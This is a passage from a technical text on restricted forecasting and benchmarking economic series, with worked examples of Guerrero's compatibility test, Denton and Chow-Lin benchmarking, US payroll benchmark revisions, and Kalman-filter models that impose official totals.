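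The test can be very lenient when the model's forecasts are uncertain. In this example, they are so uncertain that the test would accept any annual total between about −5.8 and 6.5 at the 5% level. Errors in the parts can also cancel, so K can be small even when the nowcasts are bad. A forecaster who runs the test every quarter at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm every five years, so a single rejection is a reason to investigate before changing anything.

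### What to do after a rejection

A rejection means the discrepancy is too large for the model's stated errors to explain. It does not show what caused the discrepancy. Guerrero sorts the possible responses by which source the forecaster still trusts.

If the forecaster trusts the nowcasts more than the total, the total is open to question. The easiest explanations to check first are that the total covers more of the economy than the parts do, or that its seasonal adjustment differs. If the total contains error, the forecaster can add a variance for that error to CΣC′, which lowers K and leaves some of the discrepancy in place. Guerrero recommends this treatment for expert judgments and for forecasts from other models.

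If the total is sound, something is wrong with the model. Its coefficients may have changed, and the forecaster then has to decide which ones and re-estimate them. Σ may also be too small, for instance because it comes from an unusually calm period, in which case the nowcasts could be reasonable even though the test rejects them.

The model may also have described the past well but stopped fitting after a structural change, such as a tax reform or a new way of measuring the series. Guerrero and Peña (1995), in *Linear Combination of Information in Time Series Analysis*, treat two versions of this case. In the simpler one, the change shifts all future values by the same unknown amount, which they estimate from the total. If the annual total in the worked example were 6, the discrepancy would be 5.65, and each quarterly forecast would rise by one-fourth of that, about 1.41.

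| Quarter | Least-squares rule, total of 6 | Equal shift, total of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

The two columns show different paths for output. Under the least-squares rule, ordinary shocks accumulate and output peaks in the third quarter, whereas with an equal shift, output jumps at once and then drifts down. The forecaster cannot tell from the total alone which path occurred. Using the total to estimate the shift makes both the discrepancy and K zero by construction, so neither can test the equal-shift assumption, and the forecaster needs outside evidence that something changed and when.

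In the other version, the change adds random noise to each future value. This increases every variance in Σ by the same amount and leaves the covariances unchanged. An extra variance of 1 per quarter would reduce K for a total of 6 from 3.25 to 2.31 and make the weights slightly more equal. This version suits a forecaster who expects disruption but doesn't know its direction.

These choices arose when Guerrero monitored the 2001 growth target of 4.5%. With data up to the third quarter of 2000, K was 0.40, and with one more quarter it was 0.22, so the target looked feasible. GDP for the first quarter of 2001 then fell below the model's 90% interval. When Guerrero imposed that figure together with the target, K rose to 4.06. With two restrictions this is not significant at the 10% level, but he judged that compatibility was no longer clear. After the second quarter, imposing only the two published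 figures gave K = 6.64, which is significant at the 5% level.

The published figures were measurements, so this last rejection counted against the model. Guerrero had too few new observations to build another, so he kept the old model, imposed the published quarterly figures exactly, and replaced the target with a lower one that the forecasts did not have to meet exactly. The original target had been 75% of the original forecast, so he set the new targets at 75% of the updated forecasts, which gave 2.6% and then 1.1%. The resulting forecasts for growth in 2001 were 2.8% and then 1.2%.

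Imposing the published quarters was sensible, but the new targets added little. They came from the model's own forecasts and a ratio with no statistical basis, so they could not correct the model. The forecasts also relied on coefficients estimated before the apparent break.

### Several series and estimated parameters

Guerrero's last calculation shows a weakness of testing several restrictions together. When he added a third restriction, growth of exactly 1.1%, to the two published quarters, K rose only from 6.64 to 6.70 because the model already nearly satisfied it. But with three restrictions instead of two, the probability of a value at least that large rose from 0.04 to 0.08. The published quarters were as surprising as before, but Guerrero took the higher probability as a sign that the restrictions conflicted less with the series' history.

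Testing each restriction separately avoids this problem. Guerrero (2007), in *Pronósticos restringidos con modelos de series de tiempo múltiples y su aplicación*, uses separate and joint tests with vector autoregressions, which forecast each of several variables from the past values of all of them. He forecasts six Mexican variables for each month of 2004, 72 values in all, subject to government targets of 3.1% for GDP growth and 3.0% for inflation. C therefore has two rows and 72 columns. Its entries for unemployment are all zero, but the growth target can still change the unemployment forecasts because Σ contains the covariances between the unemployment and GDP errors.

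Each separate test divides one squared discrepancy by its variance and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Separate tests cannot replace the joint test because they ignore the correlation between discrepancies. Suppose two discrepancies each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If they turn out to be 1.5 and −1.5, each separate K is 2.25, which is acceptable. But the joint K is 22.5, well above the 5% critical value of 5.99, because two quantities that normally move together have moved far apart.

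*Restricted forecasting with VAR models* (Gomez and Guerrero, 2006) analyses the joint test for these models. *Some advances in restricted forecasting theory for multiple time series* (Gómez-Castillo, 2007), a doctoral thesis that Guerrero co-supervised, splits the joint test into single tests and derives a version that allows for estimated parameters.

That allowance matters because the chi-square distribution is derived for known model coefficients. In practice the coefficients are estimates, and their errors add to the forecast errors. If Σ leaves out this added error, CΣC′ is too small, K is too large, and the test rejects correct models too often.

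In the worked example, a coefficient of 0.5 estimated from 60 observations has a standard error of about 0.11. With a last observed value of 0.37, this uncertainty adds only about 0.02 to the total's variance of 9.83. An error in the coefficient matters more when the series is far from its average, because the coefficient multiplies the last value. If that value were 3, the extra variance would be about 1.2, and a test meant to reject a correct model 5% of the time would reject it about 6% of the time.

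The distortion can be larger in a vector autoregression, which has many more coefficients. Guerrero's 2004 model has 18 coefficients on past values in each equation, estimated from about seven years of monthly data. He describes the chi-square distribution as an approximation. His GDP errors also fail a test of normality. Easter fell in March in 1997 and 2002, which made output in April of those years much higher than the model predicted. With occasional errors of that size, large values of K are more common than the chi-square distribution implies, especially when a total covers only a few months. A forecaster with a long record of past nowcasts can check the threshold by counting how often K exceeded 3.84. For a single total, this should have happened about twice in 40 quarters.

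## Benchmarking a frequent series while preserving its movements

The least-squares rule requires an error covariance matrix, which statistical offices often do not have. When an office obtains an annual total for a quarterly series it has already published, it may know only that the total comes from fuller sources and that the quarterly series is the sole evidence of what happened within the year. Benchmarking adjusts the frequent series to the more reliable totals while preserving its movements as far as possible.

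Statisticians call the frequent series the indicator. It can measure the same thing as the total, as customs records of imports do, or serve as a proxy for it, as an index of industrial production does for the value added by manufacturing. The standard guidance is *Benchmarking and Reconciliation*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's 2017 manual on quarterly national accounts. It advises statistical offices to check the quality of an annual figure before adjusting quarterly data to match it, because matching a poor total makes good data worse.

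### Pro-rata scaling and the step problem

The simplest adjustment, pro-rata scaling, multiplies each quarter of the indicator by the official annual total divided by the indicator's sum for that year. Suppose an indicator stands at 100 for eight quarters, and the official totals are 400 for the first year and 440 for the second. The ratios are 1 and 1.1, so the adjusted series is 100 in each quarter of the first year and 110 in each quarter of the second. The quarters add up to both totals, but the series jumps by 10% at the turn of the year even though the indicator did not change.

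The IMF calls this the step problem. Scaling a whole year by one number leaves growth within the year unchanged, so the entire difference in annual growth between the indicator and the benchmark falls on the first quarter. In the IMF's example, the indicator grows by 0.8% in the first quarter of 2011 and by 1.1% in the first quarter of 2012. Pro-rata scaling changes these rates to 2.1% and −0.7%, so a steady expansion appears to speed up and then contract. Such false turning points interfere with forecasting and seasonal adjustment, and the IMF considers pro-rata scaling unacceptable for quarterly accounts.

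### Denton's method

In 1971 the economist Frank Denton proposed spreading the correction smoothly. Let Iₜ be the indicator in quarter t and Xₜ the benchmarked value. The additive version of his method chooses the values of X that minimise

Σ [(Xₜ − Iₜ) − (Xₜ₋₁ − Iₜ₋₁)]²

while satisfying every annual total. The sum runs from the second quarter to the last. Since Xₜ − Iₜ is the correction to quarter t, the formula penalises changes in the correction and ignores its size. Adding 10 to every quarter costs nothing, whereas a correction that goes from 0 to 10 in one quarter, as in the pro-rata solution, costs 10² = 100.

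The flat-indicator case can be solved by hand. Let the corrections be d₁ to d₈. Setting the derivatives to zero, with one Lagrange multiplier for each annual total, shows that the quarterly change in d rises or falls by a constant amount within each year. The changes before the first quarter and after the last count as zero, so the seven changes between quarters must be a, 2a, 3a, 4a, 3a, 2a and a. The first year's corrections must sum to zero, so 4d₁ + 10a = 0 and d₁ = −2.5a. The second year's corrections then sum to 44a, which must equal 40, so a ≈ 0.909.

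| Quarter | Pro rata | Denton | Change in Denton series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, Q1 | 100 | 97.73 | |
| Year 1, Q2 | 100 | 98.64 | 0.91 |
| Year 1, Q3 | 100 | 100.45 | 1.82 |
| Year 1, Q4 | 100 | 103.18 | 2.73 |
| Year 2, Q1 | 110 | 106.82 | 3.64 |
| Year 2, Q2 | 110 | 109.55 | 2.73 |
| Year 2, Q3 | 110 | 111.36 | 1.82 |
| Year 2, Q4 | 110 | 112.27 | 0.91 |

The largest quarterly change is now 3.64 instead of 10, and the sum of squared changes falls from 100 to 36.4. But the second year's total now also changes the first year's quarterly figures. They still add up to 400, but they rise by 5.6% from the first quarter to the last, although neither the indicator nor the first year's total suggested any growth.

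Whether that is an improvement depends on why the indicator missed the increase. If it gradually drifted away from the economy, for example because it omitted new firms, a smooth correction is plausible. Additive Denton is the least-squares rule for an indicator whose error follows a random walk, meaning that each quarter's error equals the previous quarter's plus a new shock. But if a new tax or a change of definition took effect on 1 January, the step was real and Denton's method spreads it over two years. The IMF recommends building a known break into the indicator before benchmarking. Once the break is included, the indicator is 100 in the first year and 110 in the second, and Denton's method leaves it unchanged.

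Denton's original formula also contained a term for the first quarter, which in effect assumed that the correction was zero before the series began. Pierre Cholette showed in 1984 that this assumption can distort the results. Suppose both annual totals are 440 and the indicator is again flat at 100. The formula without the extra term gives the obvious answer of 110 in every quarter. The original formula gives 105.8, 109.8, 112.0, 112.5, 111.1, 110.2, 109.5 and 109.2. This rise and fall comes entirely from the starting assumption.

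### Additive and proportional corrections

Denton's proportional version smooths the ratio of the benchmarked series to the indicator:

Σ [Xₜ/Iₜ − Xₜ₋₁/Iₜ₋₁]².

The additive and proportional versions give the same answer for a flat indicator but differ when the indicator has large seasonal swings. Suppose the quarters of one year are 80, 100, 100 and 120, and the official total is 480. The additive version adds 20 to each quarter, so growth from the first quarter to the second falls from 25% to 20%. The proportional version multiplies each quarter by 1.2, which gives 96, 120, 120 and 144 and keeps growth at 25%. With only one annual total, there is no step between years to smooth, so pro-rata adjustment gives the same result as the proportional version. The IMF prefers the proportional version because the errors and seasonal swings of most economic series grow with their level. Large downward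 additive corrections can also make a small quarter negative.

The proportional version fails when the indicator is zero, and it can produce strange movements where the indicator changes sign, as changes in inventories often do. The IMF's solution is to benchmark the opening and closing stocks, which are always positive, and then subtract the opening stock from the closing stock.

Users of quarterly accounts mostly look at growth rates, which neither formula targets directly. An office could minimise the squared differences between the growth rates of X and those of I. The IMF calls this criterion ideal in theory but impractical, because Xₜ₋₁ appears in a denominator and a computer has to search for the minimum, which can be slow or fail. Proportional Denton approximates the ideal criterion very closely unless the ratio jumps or the indicator is volatile. *Growth Rates Preservation (GRP)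 temporal benchmarking* (2018) finds that versions of the criterion that treat past and future symmetrically preserve growth rates slightly better than proportional Denton. For most series, that gain hardly justifies giving up proportional Denton, which needs only matrix algebra.

All these formulas adjust one series at a time. Quarterly GDP for Spain's regions is a harder problem because it has to agree with both annual regional totals and quarterly national ones. Rojo-García and Sanz-Gómez (2020) solve it in a single step in *Benchmarking and Reconciliation With Time-Varying Cross-Coefficients*.

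### Chow and Lin's regression

Proportional Denton takes the indicator's percentage movements at face value, apart from a slow drift in the ratio. Gregory Chow and An-loh Lin, also writing in 1971, estimated the relationship between the two series instead. Their model for a single indicator is

Xₜ = βIₜ + uₜ, with uₜ = ρuₜ₋₁ + vₜ,

where β measures how strongly the target moves with the indicator, ρ how much of one quarter's error carries over to the next, and v is a random shock.

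The office estimates β and ρ from annual figures because nobody observes the quarterly values of X. Adding up the four quarters of each year gives an annual regression with the same β, and both sides of that regression are known. The office then multiplies the quarterly indicator by β. The results won't add up to the official totals, so it distributes each year's gap over the quarters with the least-squares rule, using the covariances that ρ implies.

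A regression can also include a constant, so the target need not change by the same percentage as the indicator. Suppose the estimated constant is 50 and β is 0.5. When the indicator rises from 100 to 110, the regression raises the target from 100 to 105, whereas proportional Denton would raise it by about 10%. The indicator can be in any unit, and Chow and Lin's method allows several indicators.

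In the flat example, a regression without a constant gives β = 840/800 = 1.05 and so puts every quarter at 105. The resulting annual sums are 20 above the first official total and 20 below the second. The value of ρ determines how these gaps are spread over the quarters. With ρ = 0, each quarter takes an equal share and the result is the pro-rata series, including its step. As ρ approaches 1, the result approaches Denton's. With ρ = 0.5, the quarters are 99.6, 98.8, 99.5, 102.1, 107.9, 110.5, 111.2 and 110.4, so the series still jumps by 5.8 at the turn of the year.

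The method's weakness is that the office has to estimate ρ, which describes quarterly errors, from perhaps 15 or 20 annual observations. The estimate can even be negative, in which case neighbouring corrections tend to alternate in sign and can swamp the indicator's movements. The IMF accepts the method, which many countries use, but wants statisticians to validate each regression. It recommends a single indicator with at most a constant, a β that is positive and statistically different from zero, and a ρ close to 1. Following this advice gives results fairly similar to Denton's. Some later variants avoid part of the problem. Roque Fernández's 1981 version, for example, fixes ρ at 1.

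European statistical offices can choose either Denton's method or Chow and Lin's. JDemetra+, free software from the National Bank of Belgium and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, includes both. Eurostat also issued its own guidelines on benchmarking in 2018.

### Quarters with no total yet

The quarters after the last official total matter most for nowcasting. The indicator is available for them, but the office has to decide what correction to apply. Methods that fit the past equally well can give different corrections for these quarters. The table extends the flat example to a third year in which the indicator stays at 100.

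| Method | Implied total for year 3 | Growth on year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last annual ratio (1.10) | 440.0 | 0.0% |
| Denton: last quarterly ratio (1.1227) | 449.1 | 2.1% |
| Cholette–Dagum, coefficient 0.84 | 437.4 | −0.6% |
| Chow–Lin, ρ = 0.5 | 425.1 | −3.4% |

With no official total for the third year, Denton's method minimizes changes in the quarterly ratio by holding it at its last value. The ratio rose throughout the second year and ended above that year's average, so carrying it forward amounts to forecasting that the official total will again grow faster than the indicator. Marini and Di Fonzo (2012) warn that the method can extrapolate poorly when the indicator does not track the annual totals consistently.

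Chow and Lin's method makes the opposite forecast. The last correction halves each quarter, so the series returns quickly to 105, the level the regression predicts. In Cholette and Estela Bee Dagum's 1994 method, the correction also fades, but the office chooses the rate. The series returns to its long-run ratio to the indicator, here 840/800 = 1.05. The IMF suggests a coefficient of 0.84 because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5, so about half the deviation disappears within a year. It accepts values from 0.71 to 0.93 and acknowledges that the choice has no strong theoretical basis.

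In the IMF's less artificial example, the indicator grows by 0.9% in 2013, a year with no official total. Denton's method lowers this to 0.4% because the official total grew more slowly than the indicator in 2012. The Cholette–Dagum method gives 0.9% because it treats that difference in growth as temporary.

The past ratios of total to indicator are the best guide to which treatment suits a series. If the ratio fluctuates around an average, a correction that fades is sensible. If it has been rising for years, forecasting a return to the average would repeat the same error every year, and Denton's implicit forecast may do well. If it shifted once because definitions in the annual accounts changed, the last annual ratio is the natural choice. The IMF considers two years of data enough for benchmarking the past but recommends at least five for extrapolation and ten for fitting a time-series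 model to the ratio.

An office can also put its own forecast of the ratio into Denton's formula as if it were another total. The IMF recommends this "enhanced" version whenever the ratio is predictable. Every method in the table contains a forecast, although national accounts statisticians tend to dislike publishing them, and a forecast that nobody has examined is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the third year's total turns out to be 440 and the office applies Denton's method to all twelve quarters. The latest quarter falls by 2.5%, from 112.3 to 109.5. The last quarter of the second year falls by 0.6 points, and no quarter of the first year changes by more than 0.2 points. If the office had forecast a ratio of 1.10, the enhanced formula would have produced these same figures before the total was published.

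Revisions to real series fade in the same way, so statistical offices can eventually freeze old figures. The IMF advises keeping at least two or three years open to revision. Freezing everything before the latest year would bring back the step between years.

### The US payroll survey

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) benchmarks its monthly estimate of payroll employment once a year. Each month, it surveys a sample of employers and scales the previous month's estimate by the employment growth among employers that reported in both months. It then adds a forecast of the net jobs from firms opening and closing, which the sample cannot capture in time. Errors accumulate because each estimate builds on the previous one.

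The benchmark is a nearly complete count of jobs for March. About 97% of it comes from employers' unemployment insurance tax records, and the rest from sources such as the Railroad Retirement Board. Employment is a stock variable, so the row of C has a 1 for March and zeros elsewhere.

BLS spreads the March difference back over the preceding months in a straight line. February receives eleven-twelfths of it, January ten-twelfths, and so on back to the previous April, which receives one-twelfth. Additive Denton would give the same "wedge". The correction is zero in the previous March, which BLS has already benchmarked, and equals the full difference in the new March, so twelve equal steps minimise the sum of squared monthly changes in the correction.

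The final revision lowered March 2025 employment by 862,000 jobs. The wedge therefore lowered employment by about 72,000 in April 2024, 431,000 in September and 790,000 in February 2025, and it reduced job growth by about 72,000 in each of the twelve months. This method assumes the error built up at a steady rate. If the whole error had arisen between January and March, the wedge would still have assigned three-quarters of it to the previous nine months, making a sudden downturn that the survey missed look like a long, mild slowdown.

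For the months after March, BLS starts from the new level and reapplies the survey's monthly growth, together with updated forecasts for firms opening and closing. The wedge treats the error as growing steadily up to March, while the extrapolation treats it as growing no further, except as far as the new forecasts correct for it. These forecasts can change the revisions considerably. The seasonally adjusted revision for 2024 widened from −589,000 in March to −711,000 in September, then narrowed to −610,000 in December, though new seasonal factors and late survey replies also contributed to these changes (BLS, 2025).

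The benchmark revises 21 months of data that are not seasonally adjusted, from the April after the previous benchmark to the December after the new one. BLS leaves earlier months of those data unchanged, which is safe because each March level is fixed and a correction cannot spread past it.

### How large the payroll revisions have been

BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) gives the final revision for March 2025, the largest in percentage terms in over a decade. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate for March 2026, and the final one is due in February 2027. The figures below are not seasonally adjusted.

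| March of | Revision to employment | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −7,000 | under 0.05 |
| 2022 | +506,000 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | −187,000 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | −598,000 | −0.4 |
| 2025 | −862,000 | −0.5 |
| 2026 (preliminary) | −79,000 | −0.1 |

Over ten years the revisions have averaged 0.2% in absolute size, which is small relative to the level of nearly 160 million jobs but large relative to its growth. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the revised data cut job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, so an adjustment of about half a per cent in the level removed more than two-thirds of the year's growth.

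Errors in different industries can cancel, so the March revision is an imperfect measure of the survey's accuracy, although many people treat it as one, as Loewenstein and Dey (2017) note. The 2021 revision was only −7,000, but it included a decrease of 572,000 in leisure and hospitality and increases of 307,000 in trade, transportation and utilities, 249,000 in government and 218,000 in professional and business services. Errors also partly cancel in the preliminary figure for 2026, since private employment was 178,000 too high and government employment about 99,000 too low. The tax records contain errors too, so part of any revision may not reflect errors in the survey.

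A report on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd attributes unusually large revisions since the pandemic to low survey response and problems with the measurement models. The table supports this for 2024 and 2025 but not for 2021 or 2023. If the survey had kept overstating growth by 72,000 jobs a month after March 2025, the revision for March 2026 would have been about as large as the one before. The preliminary estimate of that revision is less than a tenth as large, so carrying the adjustment forward, with new forecasts for firms opening and closing, worked well this time. It worked badly a year earlier, when one large overstatement followed another.

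### Estimating the payroll benchmark early

BLS waits until the following February to incorporate the March count into its published monthly series, but most of the tax records are available well before then, so it announces a preliminary revision in late summer. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) put the revision for March 2025 at −911,000, which overstated the final reduction by 49,000. The preliminary figure for March 2024 was further off, at −818,000 compared with a final revision of −598,000.

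That earlier miss may explain why some forecasters expected the 2025 figure to shrink more than it did. Shortly before the final release, Joe Brusuelas, an economist at the consulting firm RSM, forecast a revision of about −720,000. His *Market minute the upcoming benchmark revisions to jobs data* also cites an estimate of −600,000 by Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell. Both adjusted figures were further from the outcome than the preliminary count was.

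Early benchmarks matter more for state figures than for the national figure. Preliminary revisions for March 2026 averaged 0.4% in absolute size across the states, according to BLS, and the final state benchmarks will not appear until March 2027. Some regional Federal Reserve banks benchmark employment sooner, using the tax records as they come out each quarter. The Dallas Fed does this for Texas, and the Philadelphia Fed does it for all the states.

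The method replaces the survey estimates with the count, Q, up to the latest month it covers, T. For later months it extends the count with the growth of the survey estimate, S:

Eₜ = Q_T × Sₜ/S_T for t > T.

This method again carries the last ratio forward, but from a benchmark that is months old instead of up to two years old. The count and the survey have different seasonal patterns, so economists seasonally adjust the two stretches separately to avoid creating false movements where they join.

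Early benchmarks can still mislead. In December 2022 the Philadelphia Fed estimated that US employment had grown by only about 10,000 in the second quarter of 2022, while the payroll survey showed growth of about a million. If the gap had persisted, the March 2023 benchmark would have lowered the payroll estimate by roughly a million jobs, but it lowered it by 187,000. Seasonal differences between the count and the survey, and later corrections to the tax records, can open a large gap in one quarter that closes over the following year. Comparing one March with the next avoids most of the seasonal problem, so an early benchmark is a better guide to growth over a full year than in a single quarter.

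## Putting the total inside a state-space model

The least-squares rule and the benchmarking methods adjust finished figures. A forecaster can instead build one model of the unpublished months and treat the official total as another piece of data about them. The forecaster can then nowcast those months, make the nowcasts agree with the total and forecast later months in a single calculation.

### Hidden months and observed data

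A state-space model consists of two equations. The state equation describes how values that nobody observes, together called the state, change from one period to the next. The observation equation relates the published data to the state. In a very simple model, monthly output z follows a random walk, and a business survey s measures it with error:

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + aₜ

sₜ = zₜ + eₜ

Suppose a and e are independent, each with variance 1, output was exactly 100 last month, and this month's survey reads 102. The Kalman filter first predicts output of 100, with an error variance of 1, and then updates that prediction using the survey. The survey is 2 higher than predicted, and the variance of that surprise is 1 + 1 = 2. Half of the variance comes from output and half from survey error, so the filter attributes half of the surprise to output. The estimate rises to 101, and its error variance falls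 to 0.5.

Forecasters call this share the Kalman gain. Like a weight in the least-squares rule, it is a covariance divided by a variance, here the state's covariance with the surprise divided by the surprise's variance. When an observation is missing, the filter still predicts but skips the update, so it can handle series that end in different months.

### A running sum that restarts each quarter

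A quarterly total does not measure any single month, so it has no place in an observation equation that contains only the current one. The econometrician Andrew Harvey solved this problem by adding a running sum to the state. In the notation of Proietti, in *Temporal Disaggregation by State Space Methods*, but with c for the running sum and z for monthly output, it is

cₜ = ψₜcₜ₋₁ + zₜ,

where ψ is 0 in the first month of each quarter and 1 in the other two. In July the running sum is July's output, in August it is July plus August, and in September it is the whole quarter. In October it starts again. The official total is an observation of c that is missing in the first two months and has no error in the third.

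This device turns an adding-up problem into a missing-data problem. It adds only one entry to the state, whether the total covers three months or twelve. The benchmarking software described in *Generic state space form* also uses it.

Suppose output was 100 in June and follows the same random walk, this time without a survey. The filter makes the following predictions for the third quarter.

| Month | Predicted output | Error variance | Predicted running sum | Error variance | Covariance of the two errors |
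|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| August | 100 | 2 | 200 | 5 | 3 |
| September | 100 | 3 | 300 | 14 | 6 |

July's shock raises output in all three months, so it enters the quarterly total three times. August's shock enters twice and September's once, which gives the total a variance of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. September's output contains each shock once, so its covariance with the total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

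The office then publishes a total of 306, which is 6 more than predicted. The gain for September is 6/14, so the estimate rises by 2.57 to 102.57. The gain for the running sum is 14/14 = 1, so the sum becomes exactly 306. Because output follows a random walk, the forecast for October also rises from 100 to 102.57, and its error variance falls from 4 to 1.43. Benchmarking would have needed a separate assumption about how to extend the correction into October.

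The filter also provides the compatibility test. For this total K is 36/14 = 2.57, which is not significant at the 5% level.

### Why earlier months change

The filter updates only the current state, so its estimates for July and August are still 100. A second calculation, the Kalman smoother, works backwards from the latest month to revise the earlier estimates. July and August are part of the total, so an unexpectedly high total is evidence that they were high. Their covariances with the total are 3 and 5, so their estimates rise by 3/14 and 5/14 of the 6-point surprise.

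| Month | Before the total | After the total | Error variance before | Error variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 100 | 101.29 | 1 | 0.36 |
| August | 100 | 102.14 | 2 | 0.21 |
| September | 100 | 102.57 | 3 | 0.43 |
| October (forecast) | 100 | 102.57 | 4 | 1.43 |

The three months now add up to 306, and applying the least-squares rule to the whole quarter at once gives the same figures. An equal split would put every month at 102. The model's estimates rise gradually instead because output was 100 in June, and a jump of 2 in one month followed by no change would be less likely.

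The same calculation can include a survey. If July's survey had read 102, as in the first example, the model would have predicted a total of 303 before the official figure came out. Adjusting to the published 306 would then have given estimates of 101.47 for July, 102.11 for August and 102.42 for September. July's estimate is higher than it would be without the survey, and September's is a little lower.

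Later totals also change the estimates for these months. If the fourth quarter's total is 314, compared with a forecast of 307.71, the September estimate rises to 103.02, while August falls to 101.99 and July to 100.98. The three months still add up to 306, but the strong fourth quarter suggests that output was already climbing faster in the third.

The European accounting rules favour the method whose estimates for the current year change least when the annual total arrives. Proietti notes that this treats the estimates made with that total as final, although later totals usually change them again. The one exception he names is Chow and Lin's method with no carry-over between errors.

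### Estimating the model from the totals

The forecaster estimates the parameters of a state-space model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed surprises most probable. Proietti puts the regression methods of Chow and Lin and of Fernández in state-space form, so the forecaster can compare their likelihoods and surprises.

Estimation is still difficult when the only data on the target are annual. Proietti simulated 1,000 series of 120 quarters, summed each into 30 annual totals, and tried to recover Chow and Lin's carry-over coefficient ρ, whose true value was 0.75. When he treated the regression's other coefficients as fixed unknowns, the estimates of ρ were 0.17 too low on average, with a typical error of about 0.45. Treating those coefficients as random, with unlimited prior variance, reduced the bias to 0.05 and the typical error to 0.23. An error of 0.23 can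 still be the difference between a correction that fades within a year and one that lasts for several years.

He also tested three models on Italian metals output. Starting in 1992, he forecast the four quarters of each year and then measured how much the estimates changed once the annual total was available. Fernández's model, in which errors follow a random walk, had smaller revisions than two versions of Chow and Lin's on every measure he used. One of those versions included a linear trend and did badly mainly because it missed an expansion in 1996, though with only twelve years of revisions, one such year can determine the ranking.

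### Weights for growth rates

Many models describe growth instead of levels, and the total is then a growth rate too. Koop, McIntyre and colleagues (2018), in *Regional Output Growth in the United Kingdom*, link annual growth to quarterly growth by

g(year) ≈ ¼g₄ + ½g₃ + ¾g₂ + g₁ + ¾g₀ + ½g₋₁ + ¼g₋₂,

where g₁ to g₄ are growth in the four quarters of the year, and g₀, g₋₁ and g₋₂ are growth in the last three quarters of the year before. All the rates are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when growth is small.

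The weights come from comparing the average of this year's four quarters with the average of last year's. Growth in the first quarter raises all four quarters of this year and none of last year's, so it has a weight of 1. Growth in the fourth quarter raises one of this year's four quarters, so it has a weight of 1/4. Growth late last year raises this year's average more than last year's, so it has a partial weight. The weights add up to 4, so steady growth of 1% a quarter gives 4% a year.

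An annual figure therefore provides little information about how fast the economy was growing at the end of the year. Suppose quarterly growth shocks are independent and have the same variance, and annual growth is one percentage point higher than expected. Without other data, this raises estimated growth by 0.36 points in the first quarter and by only 0.09 in the fourth. It also raises the estimate for the last quarter of the previous year by 0.27 points.

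To use these weights, the state has to hold seven quarters of growth. One row of the observation equation applies the seven weights to give the annual figure, which is missing except in the fourth quarter. The first section's weights for monthly growth within a quarter work the same way, with five months in the state. Weekly models need more complicated restrictions because months and quarters contain different numbers of weeks. *High-Dimensional Conditionally Gaussian State Space Models with Missing Data* (2023) uses such restrictions to tie weekly estimates of US GDP to the quarterly figures.

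### What logarithms lose

The growth formulas use geometric averages, so the months may not add up to the published total when a forecaster converts the growth rates back into levels.

The gap is negligible when output is similar from month to month. For the smoothed figures of 101.29, 102.14 and 102.57, it is about 0.001%. It is much larger when output changes suddenly. Suppose output is 100 in every month of one quarter and 100, 100 and 70 in the next. The quarterly total falls by 10%, or 10.5% in logarithms, but the formula gives 11.9%. A model that imposes the published figure exactly would have to underestimate the fall in the third month.

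The shortcut is more doubtful across regions, which differ in size far more than months do. Koop and colleagues approximate UK growth by an unweighted average of regional growth rates, although the exact weights are the regions' shares of output. They include an error term in this restriction, partly because it is approximate.

Proietti shows how to keep the logarithms and still satisfy the total exactly:

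1. Choose trial values for the months.
2. Replace the exponential function, which converts logarithms into levels, with a straight line that touches it at those values. The running sum is then linear.
3. Run the filter and smoother, and use the results as new trial values.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

Repeating the pass makes the final monthly estimates add up to the total. A single pass would leave a small gap, which Proietti distributed by Denton's method in earlier work. Proietti and Moauro use the repeated version to estimate monthly GDP consistent with the quarterly figures. This version requires more computation and gives only an approximate likelihood.

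### Adding a cross-sectional restriction

The running sum links months, but a national total links regions at the same date. Doran (1992), in *Constraining Kalman Filter and Smoothing Estimates to Satisfy Time-Varying Restrictions*, imposes such a restriction by adding a row to the observation equation. If z contains regional output, s the regional surveys and H the matrix that relates them, the extended equation is

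```
[ s ]   [ H ]       [ e ]
[   ] = [   ] z  +  [   ]
[ y ]   [ C ]       [ 0 ]
```

The new row is the restriction y = Cz, written as an observation without error, and the filter needs no other change. Because the row has no error, the updated estimates satisfy the restriction exactly, whatever the survey data are. Doran proves this for both the filter and the smoother. C can change from period to period, as it must when it contains output shares that the forecaster updates every year.

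Suppose output in two regions follows independent random walks. The latest figures are 60 for the East and 40 for the West, and their shocks have variances of 1 and 3 respectively. If national output is 102 instead of the expected 100, the filter raises the East by a quarter of the difference, to 60.5, and the West by three quarters, to 41.5. Next quarter's forecasts start from these figures.

Errors in the split between the regions still accumulate. With a national total every quarter, the error variance of each region's estimate grows by 0.75 a quarter and reaches 3 after a year. Without the totals, it would reach 4 for the East and 12 for the West. The totals reduce the error variance most for the West, the more volatile region, but both estimates still need occasional regional data.

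If the model includes the national total for every quarter and the annual total for every region, one total is redundant, because the regional annual totals and the four national totals add up to the same figure. The other totals determine it exactly, so its prediction error has a variance of zero and the filter would have to divide by zero. The forecaster has to drop the redundant total or allow it a small error.

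The method suits any set of accounts that must add up. *Estimation under exact linear time-varying constraints, with an application to population projections* (1996) applies the Kalman filter to state populations when the national population is known each year. *Forecasting multivariate time series with linear restrictions using constrained structural state‐space models* (Pandher, 2002) builds the adding-up rules of Germany's monetary accounts into the model and reports a 25% gain in forecasting efficiency over an unrestricted model.

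### Nowcasting with annual GDP only

In 2025, 34% of economies had only an annual official total, according to *Nowcasting Low-Income Countries Through Global Linkages* (Akbal and Giannone, 2026). Some of them take more than a year to publish it.

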